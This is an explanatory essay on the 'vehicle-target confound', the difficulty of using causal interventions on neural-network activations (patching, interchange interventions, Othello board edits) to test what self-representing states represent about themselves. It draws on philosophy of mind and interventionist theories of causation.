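# The vehicle-target confound in causal interventions on self-representing states

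## What is a self-representing state, and how is a network state tested for what it represents?

Researchers usually test what a state in a brain or neural network represents by changing it from outside and observing what happens next. This works well for most states because the change doesn't affect what the state is about. But some theories of consciousness hold that a conscious state is about itself. Changing such a state changes both the vehicle, which does the representing, and the target, which is represented. If behaviour then shifts, researchers can't simply attribute the shift to what the state represented about itself. This is the vehicle-target confound. Philosophers of mind have written a lot about self-representing states, and machine-learning researchers have written a lot about intervention tests, but neither group has a settled name for this problem.

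### Vehicle, content and target

In a street map of Lisbon, the paper and ink are what philosophers call the vehicle, the physical item that carries the information. The content is how the city would have to be for the map to be right, with a bridge here and a one-way street there. The target is Lisbon itself. If the city pulls down the bridge, the map still shows it and is now wrong. Drawing an extra bridge on the map changes the vehicle and the content but not Lisbon, so a driver who trusts the map will look for a bridge that isn't there.

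Suppose a sign in a corridor reads "Exit to the left. This sign is green." The second sentence is about the sign that carries it, so vehicle and target coincide, but the sentence can still be false, as it would be on a red sign. A self-representing state is likewise its own target, wholly or in part, and its reflexive content is whatever it represents about itself. The sign also has the ordinary job of directing people out of the building, which it can do even if nobody cares about its colour. The first-order role of a mental or computational state is its corresponding job of representing the world and driving behaviour, apart from anything it represents about itself.

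The case for mental states that represent themselves usually starts from the idea that the same kind of state can be conscious or unconscious. A driver lost in thought, for example, steers around obstacles that he must have seen but was never aware of seeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, one natural account of the difference is the Transitivity Principle, on which a conscious state is one whose subject is somehow aware of being in it. Higher-order theories explain that awareness by a second state that represents the first. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out the critics' regress objection, that the second state either needs a third to make it conscious or is unconscious, in which case it is odd that it should make anything else conscious. The second state might also occur without a first state to represent. Same-order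 theories try to avoid both problems by having the conscious state represent itself, as a whole or through one of its parts. The question also applies to machines, because these theories are about what represents what, which doesn't obviously require a brain. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) treats sustained self-reference as one of the properties to look for in an artificial system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a self-referential loop as the key feature of the higher-order view. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) finds that several theories require a system to represent some state as its own, and looks for a minimal version of this in artificial agents.

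### What there is to change inside a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which determine each layer's arithmetic, stay fixed after training. When people ask what a network represents at some moment, the activations are the candidate vehicles, meaning the things that might do the representing.

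A list of 512 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Moving along a direction in that space changes many activations together in fixed proportions, and a few directions together define a subspace. Directions matter because single units are often poor vehicles. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a unit commonly helps encode several concepts, and that the encoding of a single concept is commonly spread over many units.

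Transformers, the design behind today's language models, keep a vector for each word or piece of a word in the text. Each layer reads from these vectors, computes something, and adds the result back in. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, and in models that generate text they carry it only from earlier words to later ones. Within a single pass, then, information moves only up the layers and forward along the text. A recurrent network has a loop, in which its state at one moment goes back through the same circuitry as an input to the next. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) illustrates the difference with a board game of up to 60 moves. A recurrent network could track the board by updating it after each move, but a transformer that worked this way would need 60 layers. Transformers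 do have a kind of loop when they generate text, because each word they produce becomes part of the next input. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* distinguishes that kind of self-reference, which a prompt can set off, from feedback in the architecture.

### From reading a state to swapping it

The easiest way to guess what some activations represent is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a feature from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the point formally in *Causal Abstractions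 of Neural Networks*, using a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

On the mainstream accounts that Millière and Buckner summarise, activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent it. Probing provides evidence about the first condition, but testing the other two requires intervening on the activations.

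The standard intervention is activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the experimenter gives a language model the words "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its activations. In the second, the model gets the same sentence about Germany and completes it with "Berlin". The third repeats the Germany run, but the experimenter overwrites the activations at one chosen place in the network with those saved from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", it depends on something at that place. Repeating the third run at many places shows where in the network the dependence lies.

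It is less clear what the overwritten activations represent. The flip would look the same whether they represented France, Paris, or a set of facts about French geography. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about which quantity the activations encode and how the network uses it.

### The addition example

An interchange intervention uses the same swap to test a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result somewhere, and then adds z. We can write this as a causal model with one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and an output, S + z.

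On the input (1, 2, 3), called the base, the model gives 6. On a second input (4, 5, 6), called the source, S takes the value 9. If we run the model on the base again but force S to be 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. So if the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 12 when we run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite the activations that supposedly store x + y with their values from the run on (4, 5, 6). Because 12 is the wrong sum for both inputs, that answer would be hard to explain unless the network contained something like S.

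A single result of 12 rules out some rival hypotheses, but not all. If the activations carried only x, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they carried the finished sum, it would give 15. If they stored y + z, however, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, because each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since the swap would still give 12 if the activations stored x + y but would give 15 if they stored y + z. Experimenters therefore need to test many pairs of base and source inputs. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million such pairs, and the hypothesis is fully right about those activations only if the network and the model give the same output for every pair. The place that supposedly stores z then needs a matching test.

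Passing the swap test also limits what else the activations can represent. They might correlate with z, and a probe might recover z from them, but if the swaps come out as predicted, that information about z does not affect the output.

### Causal abstraction

The addition test checks for a general relation called causal abstraction, between a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H. Here L is the network with all its activations, and H is the two-step sum. An alignment connects the two models. As *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it, an alignment assigns each variable of H its own non-overlapping group of variables in L. Variables in L that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover group. For each variable of H, the alignment also includes a rule that translates the activations in its group into a value of that variable.

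H is then a causal abstraction of L, under that alignment, when it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and carries it out on the simple model. In symbols, following Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting some activations, and ω(i) is its counterpart in the simple model H, such as setting S to 9. Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished running, and τ translates activations into values of H's variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in H.

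This is a claim about causes, and getting from it to a claim about representation takes another step. Geiger, Harding and Icard take that step using a familiar philosophical view, that a vehicle gets its content partly from its causes and partly from its effects. If this view is right, finding the causal role of a group of activations goes a long way towards finding their content. The later argument about self-representing states relies heavily on this view.

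Real networks rarely match the simple model exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the simple model's. On a yes-or-no task, an uninformative hypothesis can score around 50 per cent by chance. If base and source are always the same input, the measure is just ordinary task accuracy, so a high score is informative only when the swaps bring in values that the base input would not have produced.

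### Searching for the right directions

In the addition example, the experimenter knew where to look. In practice, finding the right units is most of the difficulty, and a correct hypothesis can fail if the experimenter looks at the wrong ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and has to answer "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output unit adds the hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

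In this example, the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). The hidden units are about −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and about 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. If the first hidden unit stored the first input, copying its value from the source would turn the base into (true, true), and the answer would be "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly the first input. Copying that coordinate from the source and rotating forward again gives hidden units of 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is then 0.08, so the answer is "true". The network did store the two inputs separately, along directions that don't line up with its units.

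Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It starts with a random rotation, applies it to the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates between source and base, and rotates back. It then compares the network's answer with the simple model's answer under the same swap. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. This changes only the hypothesis about where the network encodes the variables, while the network and the simple model stay fixed.

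Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the second. In the first hidden layer, the learned search reached 100 per cent accuracy, while trying out groups of whole units reached at most 60 per cent. By the third layer the learned search was at chance too, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

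Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can leave open what a subspace represents, even setting aside the faults of learned subspaces themselves. They tested whether BERT, an older language model, represents the relation between two words when one entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Accuracy again reached 100 per cent. But a second rotation could split the subspace into a part for the first word and a part for the second, with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, so the apparent representation of a relation was a pair of word representations. The same check on the matching-pairs network got 51 per cent, meaning that the relation there did not split in this way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses the method, applying a learned subspace and the same accuracy measure to arithmetic in the language model Llama.

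### Why editing a state is persuasive

A passenger can test whether the driver is using the map by drawing in an extra bridge, as in the earlier example, and seeing where the car goes. If it heads for the riverbank, the driver is following what the map shows, because Lisbon itself hasn't changed.

The same reasoning makes interventions on networks convincing. An experimenter edits an internal state without changing the thing in the world that the state is about. Behaviour then changes in the particular way that would make sense if the world matched the edited state. Since the world did not change, the experimenter attributes the change in behaviour to the state's content.

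The best-known example began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves in Othello. In this board game, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as A4, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the board from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The error rate for linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, never fell below 20 per cent.

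They then picked one square on the board, for instance one with a white disc, and changed the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. The next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every layer from there to the top. The moves already played were still in the input, and the layers above could still use them to work out the old board. The edits therefore didn't change the target, which was the board produced by those moves.

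Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards are better evidence because they could not have appeared in training, so the predictions can't have come from memorizing which moves usually follow.

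A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it may have been computing the board while the transformer did something else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attaches this caution to the original study. A 2023 follow-up by Nanda and colleagues largely resolved this concern. They found that the network tracks whether each disc is "mine" or "yours", labels that swap every turn, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white. With the squares relabelled, a linear probe was more than 99 per cent accurate in the later layers. Editing also became simpler. Adding one vector at each layer flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors against 2.72 without the edit, and adding a different vector emptied a square, with 0.02 errors against 2.73. Late in the game, the network often computed legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably has some shortcut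 for crowded positions. Edits to the board still worked on those endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors.

Later work mostly strengthened the case. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned closely similar board features. This finding came from comparing the models' activations, so it is evidence of what information is present more than of how the models use it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model held a second copy of the board. When the directions used by the linear probe were deleted and a new probe was trained on what remained, accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to 33 per cent, which is chance with three options per square. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in models that had learned more than one set of rules, and found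 that a probe trained on one version of the game could also be used to edit the model's representation of the board in another.

A representation must be capable of error, and probing doesn't settle whether the activations meet this condition. The edits show that they do. After an edit, the activations misrepresent the board, and the network's predictions still follow them. The error is clear because the moves already played determine the real board, and the edit leaves those moves unchanged in the input.

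## What goes wrong when the state being changed is also the thing represented?

The Othello edits were good evidence because they changed the model's representation of the board without changing the board itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar test with words. An experimenter leaves the word "these" in the text but edits a language model's representation of it from plural to singular, then checks whether "apple" has become more likely to follow than "apples".

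Suppose instead that some activations represented their own condition, such as their strength. The input would then not keep the target fixed, because editing the activations would also change the condition they represented.

The vehicle-target confound has three parts, each of which makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the state's reflexive content. First, the experimenter can't make the state disagree with its target, because the target changes with it. Second, the edit also disturbs the state's first-order role, which might explain the new behaviour on its own. Third, the experimenter has no control edit that changes the reflexive content without changing the first-order role, or the reverse. Ordinary experiments also have overlapping roles and imperfect controls, but most of the remedies they use don't work when a state is its own target.

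### Two networks with the same wiring

Imagine a small network that controls a car. One internal variable, h, lies between 0 and 1 and rises as an obstacle gets nearer. Two functions read it:

action = f(h): brake if h is above 0.5

report = g(h): display h to one decimal place

In network A, h represents both the obstacle and itself. When its value is 0.8, part of its content is that this very state has the value 0.8. In network B, h represents only the obstacle. The same two functions read it, and the display is just a gauge wired to h.

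Now the experimenter puts an obstacle in front of the car and forces h down to 0.2. Both networks fail to brake, and both display 0.2. When the experimenter forces h up to 0.9, both brake and display 0.9. In general, setting h to a value v produces the action f(v) and the report g(v), and neither depends on what h represents. Changing the input or overriding the brake doesn't distinguish the networks either, because they have the same equations there too. Every intervention or combination of interventions therefore has the same result in A as in B, so no experiment of this kind can reveal which network is in the car.

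An edit that affects only the self-report can still fail to isolate reflexive content. Moving h from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the display while the car brakes either way, but the display in network B changes in exactly the same way. The edit therefore shows only that the display depends on finer differences in h than the brake does.

A and B differ greatly in content but have the same equations, because self-representation adds no arrow to a diagram of the network's causes. A state that represents an obstacle is usually affected by it, so the diagram has an arrow from the obstacle to h, and an experimenter can test that arrow by moving the obstacle. But a mental state can't stand in a causal relation to itself, as Kriegel (2007) points out in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*. Kriegel raises this as a problem for explaining how self-representation is possible, because naturalistic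 accounts of content require, very roughly, a causal relation between a representation and what it represents. It is also a problem for the experimenter, who has no arrow from h to itself to test.

The comparison assumes that A and B can differ in what h represents while working in the same way. Teleosemantic theories, for instance, allow this. They hold that a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training shaped it to do, so two networks with identical wiring could differ in content because they have different histories. Other theories hold that a state's present causal role fully determines its content. If one of these is right, A and B can't differ in this way, and the derivation fails as it stands.

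This doesn't help the experimenter much. If a display that reads h is enough to make h represent itself in A, it is enough in B too, and then any machine with a gauge on one of its internal variables contains a self-representing state. Someone who thinks self-representation makes a state conscious will presumably want a more demanding condition. If that condition is some further causal role, the two networks would have different equations after all, and an experiment could look for the difference once the theorist had said what the role is.

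In both networks, the display is also correct after every edit. A correct self-report is therefore weak evidence that the edited state represents itself. The possibility of causal bypassing, in which a process that doesn't involve the state produces the correct report, weakens this evidence further.

### What happens to the usual tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns the usual conditions on representation (information, use and the possibility of error) into tests for language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the same criteria to grammar. If removing the information makes performance worse, that is evidence that the model uses it. If pushing the activations towards the right answer improves performance, that is evidence of misrepresentation.

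For self-representing states, even the information test goes wrong. Harding measures the information that activations h carry about a property Z as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. If Z is just the value of h, no uncertainty remains, and the information is as high as it can be. But this is true of every state of every system. A doorknob's temperature carries complete information about the doorknob's temperature.

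*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) addresses a related worry. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink that was available at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent the ink. Yetman's explanation is that the map plays a part in its owner's street-related behaviour but not in any ink-related behaviour. This is hard to apply to h, because the brake and the display both vary with the value of h, so in one sense all of this behaviour is h-related. We want to say that the braking concerns the obstacle and the display concerns h, but the interventions show only that h causes both.

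Harding's test for use also has a control condition, which requires an edit to leave the other information in the activations roughly unchanged. Suppose an experimenter compares the probabilities BERT assigns to "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". Removing the information about which nouns are singular or plural makes the two verbs about equally likely, as predicted. But the edit might also have damaged BERT's representation of the sentence's grammatical structure, and that damage could have caused the result. Such an edit is fat-handed, meaning that it produces the effect by some route other than the variable the experimenter meant to change. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the wider difficulty the Rashomon effect. If removing information about A has the same effect on behaviour as removing information about B, the experiment can't show which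 of the two the model was using.

With BERT, researchers can try training a separate probe for grammatical structure and checking that the edit leaves its predictions roughly unchanged, or adding a penalty for disturbing that probe to the search for an edit. They can also restrict the experiment to inputs in which the two properties don't go together. All of these remedies need properties that can vary separately. In the car, the reading of the obstacle and the state's own value are the same number, so no input can produce an h of 0.8 whose own value is 0.2.

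Harding accepts that, in some cases where researchers can't control for one property while changing another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. That might be tolerable for two closely related grammatical properties. A same-order theorist would find it much harder to accept, because they think there is a fact about whether a state represents itself, and that whether the state is conscious depends on that fact.

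A state that is a single number is the hardest case. A state made of thousands of activations might carry its content about itself in a separate subspace, which an experimenter could edit without changing the rest. But then one part of the state would be representing another part, and some theorists mean something stronger by self-representation.

The test for misrepresentation has a different problem. In Harding's version, the input determines the correct answer, so that answer stays fixed while the experimenter pushes the activations towards it. When the represented property belongs to h itself, every push also changes the correct answer. For example, an edit that changes both a state's value and its representation of that value from 0.8 to 0.2 neither corrects nor introduces an error.

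Activation patching doesn't avoid this problem. Activations copied from a sentence about France into a run about Germany misrepresent the new sentence, but h represents itself, so a value of h copied from another run is as accurate in the new run as it was in the old one.

Yetman denies that a representation has to be capable of error, so h might still represent itself even if it can't misrepresent itself. A map that shows only Toronto's highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on the highways just as well as a perfect map would, so Yetman doubts that misrepresentation explains failure in the way Harding's criterion supposes. Yetman also observes that knowledge can't be false, yet presumably nobody would deny on that basis that it is representational. If this is right, experimenters would lose one of their best tests for whether a state represents itself.

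### The sentence that stays true

So far the target has moved exactly in step with the vehicle, but self-representation doesn't guarantee this. The sentence "This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true, since its words have 4, 8, 3, 9 and 7 letters. Suppose an editor tries to make it false by changing the number to thirty-three. "Three" is two letters longer than "one", so the edit changes the sentence's content and its letter count by the same amount, and the sentence is true again.

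Changing the number to thirty-two instead makes the sentence false, because "two" is as long as "one" and the sentence still has thirty-one letters. Thirty-one and thirty-three are the only numbers that make the sentence true. An editor who tried thirty-three first could easily conclude that the sentence was impossible to falsify.

"This sentence has five words" is much easier to falsify. The editor can replace "five" with "six", "nine" or any other one-word number, and the sentence will be false because it still has five words.

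Each of these sentences is about itself, so the vehicle and the target are the same item. Philosophers call this token identity. It doesn't settle whether an edit can produce an error, because that also depends on which property the sentence describes. Replacing one number word with another leaves the sentence's word count unchanged but can change its letter count. The connection is tighter in network A, where the value of h both carries the reflexive content and is what that content describes. This is property identity, and it rules out a mismatch.

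Kriegel relies on a similar distinction when discussing error. A state that represents itself can't be wrong about its own existence, since it has to exist to represent anything, but it can be wrong about its properties. A review of *Subjective Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, on Kriegel's theory, the higher-order state and the first-order state are the same state. That state could still, in principle, represent a tomato as red while representing itself as an experience of green.

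The confound is therefore weaker for some states than for others. If a state represents itself as having a property that the edit doesn't change, the experimenter can make it wrong about itself, much as Li and colleagues made the Othello network wrong about the board. But any effect of the edit may still come from the change to the state's first-order role. Suppose a club's password is a card reading "This sentence has five words." If someone changes "five" to "six", the sentence becomes false about itself, but the doorman turns the visitor away because the card no longer matches the password. He may never have counted the words. Showing that the falsehood mattered would require a version of the card that was false about itself and still matched the password, which is impossible.

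### Ismael's filing cabinet

Ismael (2006), in *Doublemindedness*, describes a model in which one item represents both something else and itself. A filing cabinet stands in a room and holds a file on everything there, including the cabinet. The cabinet's own file can't contain a copy of the whole cabinet, so it just contains the note "see cabinet". This note gives every file a second interpretation. The file about the table still represents the table, but it now also represents itself as one of the things in the cabinet. Ismael calls the outward interpretation L1 and the reflexive one L2. She suggests that minds might work the same way, so that thoughts and sensations present themselves as well as representing other things.

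The L2 interpretation can't be mistaken, because under it the cabinet represents itself as holding a file just by holding that file. Ismael explains that ignorance and error need a gap between what is represented and what does the representing, and that reflexive representation removes this gap. If somebody replaces a red file with a blue one, L2 correctly presents a blue file. The same thing happens in network A when the experimenter changes h.

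The cabinet can also describe its files in the ordinary L1 way. In Ismael's example, the file on the table is red and three-quarters of an inch thick. The cabinet records this by connecting its file about that file to its files for "red" and for the thickness. If somebody swaps the red file for a blue one without changing the connections, the cabinet wrongly describes a blue file as red. Ismael draws the same contrast for people, who can misdescribe their own thoughts but can't be wrong about them reflexively. Ismael illustrates this with the philosophers' example of Heimson, a deluded man who attributes to himself thoughts that originated in Hume's head.

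The model is useful because it contains both kinds of self-representation and only L2 rules out a mismatch. It supports little beyond that. Ismael is trying to explain why physical descriptions of the brain seem disconnected from what experience is like, and doesn't discuss experiments on the files. The paper also leaves open what, if anything, the L2 contents make the cabinet do.

If somebody removes the note, the L2 interpretation disappears, although all the other files are unchanged. If the cabinet still works as before, then cabinets with and without the note are in the same position as networks A and B. If something does change, perhaps because a person looking up the cabinet now finds an empty file, there is an effect to study. But the experimenter produced that effect by editing the note, and still doesn't know whether any other file's L2 content does anything.

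Ismael's paper also does not support the view that self-representation makes states conscious. Ismael ends it by calling self-representational analyses of consciousness as misguided as dualism.

### Is the confound harmless?

A same-order theorist could reply that nothing has gone wrong. If a state represents itself, changing the state also changes what it represents, and an edit that changed the state without changing its target would break the self-representation the experimenter wanted to study. Kriegel counts the closeness of state and target as an advantage of the theory. We seem to be aware of our own experiences immediately. On a higher-order theory, a causal process normally leads from the experience to the separate state that represents it, so the feeling of immediacy needs further explanation. A same-order theorist can say that the awareness feels immediate because nothing comes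 between the experience and its representation.

This reply is right about the effect of the state as a whole. If the car stops braking when the experimenter lowers h, then h controls the brake, and the confound casts no doubt on that. Two things can also both be real even though no experimenter can separate them.

But the reply gives no reason to credit the reflexive content with any of the effect. The theory does predict that the target will move with the state, and that behaviour will change accordingly. The rival hypothesis, that h has no reflexive content, makes the same predictions about behaviour. In terms of probability,

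odds of A over B after the edit = odds before × P(result given A) / P(result given B)

The result is equally probable in both networks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thinks A and B are equally likely before a thousand edits should still think so afterwards.

This matters particularly for Kriegel's case against higher-order theories. Kriegel objects that they make consciousness depend on a relation to a separate state, while a state's causal powers seem to come entirely from its intrinsic properties, so consciousness would have no effects. Same-order theories are supposed to avoid this by putting self-representation inside the state. But being inside the state isn't enough to give self-representation any effects. In network B, h has all the causal powers that it has in network A without representing itself. Kriegel's argument may show that self-representation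 could have effects, but we would need other evidence that it does.

How much an experimenter could do about this depends on why the state can't be wrong about itself. Kidd (2011) argues that it is logically possible for a conscious state to misrepresent itself, but contingently impossible. If the impossibility is only contingent, it depends on facts about how the state is put together, and an experimenter who could alter those facts might produce an error that never occurs naturally. For Ismael's L2 contents the impossibility is logical, so no improvement in technique would produce such an error.

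## Can an intervention change one of two things that are not causally separate?

Since about 2007, philosophers of causation have debated what an experiment can show if it can't change one thing without also changing another. Their examples are mostly minds and brains, or organisms and their parts. They aren't debating states that represent themselves, so applying their results to a state like h, the variable that controls the brake in the imaginary car, takes an extra step each time.

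### What counts as an intervention

The debate starts from a commonsense idea. According to *Causation and Manipulability*, it is roughly that if C really causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Most of the difficulty lies in "the right way". In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward gave an answer that many others have adopted. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether fertiliser makes tomato plants grow, and tosses a coin for each plant to decide whether to feed it. The toss is an intervention on feeding, with respect to growth, if it meets four conditions:

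1. The toss affects whether the plant gets fertiliser.
2. Nothing else does. If the gardener usually feeds the plants that look weak, the toss overrides that habit.
3. The toss affects growth only through the fertiliser. It fails this condition if the fertiliser comes dissolved in a litre of water and the other plants get no water.
4. The toss isn't correlated with any other cause of growth that works by a separate route, such as sunlight.

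An intervention that breaks condition 3 is fat-handed. Relative to a list of variables, feeding directly causes growth if some possible intervention on feeding would change growth (or its probability) while everything else on the list stays fixed. People don't have to be able to carry out the intervention, so the Moon can still count as a cause of the tides.

Woodward later spelled out a further requirement, independent fixability. It must be possible to set each variable to any value it can take by itself, whatever values the others are set to. Feeding and sunlight meet this requirement because a plant can have both, either one alone, or neither.

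Some pairs of variables can't be set independently of each other, however good the equipment is. They may be linked by definition, as a person's year of birth and their age in a given year are. They may be linked as part and whole. For example, a train can't leave the station while all its carriages stay behind. Or one may supervene on the other, meaning it can't change unless the other changes too. Many philosophers think mental states supervene on brain states. This dependence may run only one way, because a brain could change slightly without any change in what the person is thinking.

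Some self-representing items pass this test. An editor of "This sentence has thirty-one letters" who can change other words as well as the number can write "This remark has thirty-three letters", which still has thirty-one. The stated length can therefore vary separately from the actual length, because changing another word can compensate for changing the number.

Network A's state is a single number, h, so "the value of h" and "the value that h describes" are two names for one variable. A formal causal model could list a mismatch between the two as forbidden, but an experimenter still couldn't produce one.

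### Raising total cholesterol

Linked variables can also make it unclear which experiment someone has in mind. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, discusses a well-known example from Spirtes and Scheines. Low-density cholesterol (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HDL) prevents it. Total cholesterol is defined as the sum of the two:

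total = LDL + HDL

Suppose a patient has an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50, for a total of 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the patient's risk score for heart disease is LDL minus HDL, which starts at 100. If the total rises by 20 because LDL rises, the score goes up to 120. If it rises by 20 because HDL rises, the score falls to 80. If each rises by 10, the score stays at 100. The total is 220 in all three cases, so the question of what happens to the risk score when we raise the total by 20 has no single answer.

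Holding the other variables fixed doesn't help. If the experimenter holds both LDL and HDL fixed, total cholesterol can't rise. Raising it looks harmful if the experimenter holds only HDL fixed, and protective if they hold only LDL fixed.

An edit to a self-representing state can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, a state might consist of two activations, a and b. The car brakes when a is greater than b, and the state represents its own strength, a + b. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the strength is 0.9 and the car brakes. An experimenter wants the state to represent its strength as 1.1. Raising a to 0.7 does this, and the car still brakes. Raising b to 0.6 also does it, but the car stops braking. Someone who tried only the edit to b might conclude that the state's representation of its own strength controls the brake.

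Raising both activations by 0.1 is a better edit, because it changes the strength without changing the difference that controls the brake. If some other behaviour then changed, the braking role couldn't explain it. But the state would still represent itself correctly, since its strength would be 1.1. A mere gauge of a + b would respond in the same way, as in network B. So the edit removes only the part of the confound that comes from disturbing the first-order role.

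### Does the theory leave higher-level causes anything to do?

When you decide to raise your arm, your brain is in some particular state. Non-reductive physicalists think that the decision supervenes on the brain state without being identical to it, and that the decision helps to cause the movement. The best-known objection is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which says that if the brain state is enough to cause the movement, the decision seems to have no causal role left. Shapiro and Sober argued in 2007 that Woodward's theory could answer this objection, because it makes the question one we could test by changing people's decisions and seeing whether their arms moved.

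Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argued that Woodward's theory actually makes things worse for the decision. Call the decision M, the brain state P and the movement E. The argument goes as follows:

1. If M causes E, there is a possible intervention on M that isn't correlated with any cause of E working by a separate route. This is Woodward's condition 4.
2. P causes E.
3. M and P are different things and neither causes the other, so P's route to E doesn't go through M.
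4. The intervention must therefore be able to change M independently of P.
5. Because M supervenes on P, every change in M comes with a change in P, so no such intervention is possible.
6. So M doesn't cause E.

Leaving P off the list of variables doesn't help, because condition 4 applies to every cause of E, including unlisted ones. The same argument applies to any higher-level property that supervenes on a lower-level cause. Baumgartner rejects the conclusion and takes the argument to show that one of the premises must be wrong. Perhaps the theory of causation is too strict, or perhaps higher-level properties do reduce to lower-level ones.

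In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. As Baumgartner reconstructs the revised definitions, an intervention on M may also change P, and the experimenter doesn't have to hold P fixed. This fits ordinary scientific practice. A researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to vary the drug while keeping its chemistry the same.

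Baumgartner replies that the revision permits decisions to cause movements but provides no evidence that they do. The drug and cholesterol examples are easy because nobody thinks total cholesterol has causal powers beyond those of LDL and HDL. But many non-reductive physicalists think decisions have causal powers of their own, and on that view P is a rival explanation that the experiment hasn't ruled out.

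There are two possible causal structures: either M and P both cause E, or only P does and M merely accompanies it. They differ only in what would happen if M changed while P stayed fixed, which is impossible. Woodward's revised theory always implies the first structure, but no experiment could support it over the second. Woodward answers that if no possible intervention distinguishes the two structures, they are the same causal structure drawn in two ways. Baumgartner points out that we could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, and then M would never be a cause.

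The same dispute arises for self-representing states if we replace the decision with a state's reflexive content and the brain state with that state's activations. In a single network with fixed wiring and history, nobody can change the reflexive content without changing the activations. On Woodward's original definitions, the reflexive content therefore causes nothing. On the revised ones, if editing h changes the braking, the reflexive content causes the braking. But h's content about the obstacle also changes with h, so by the same reasoning it causes the braking too. This leaves open the same-order theorist's question of whether the reflexive content contributes anything.

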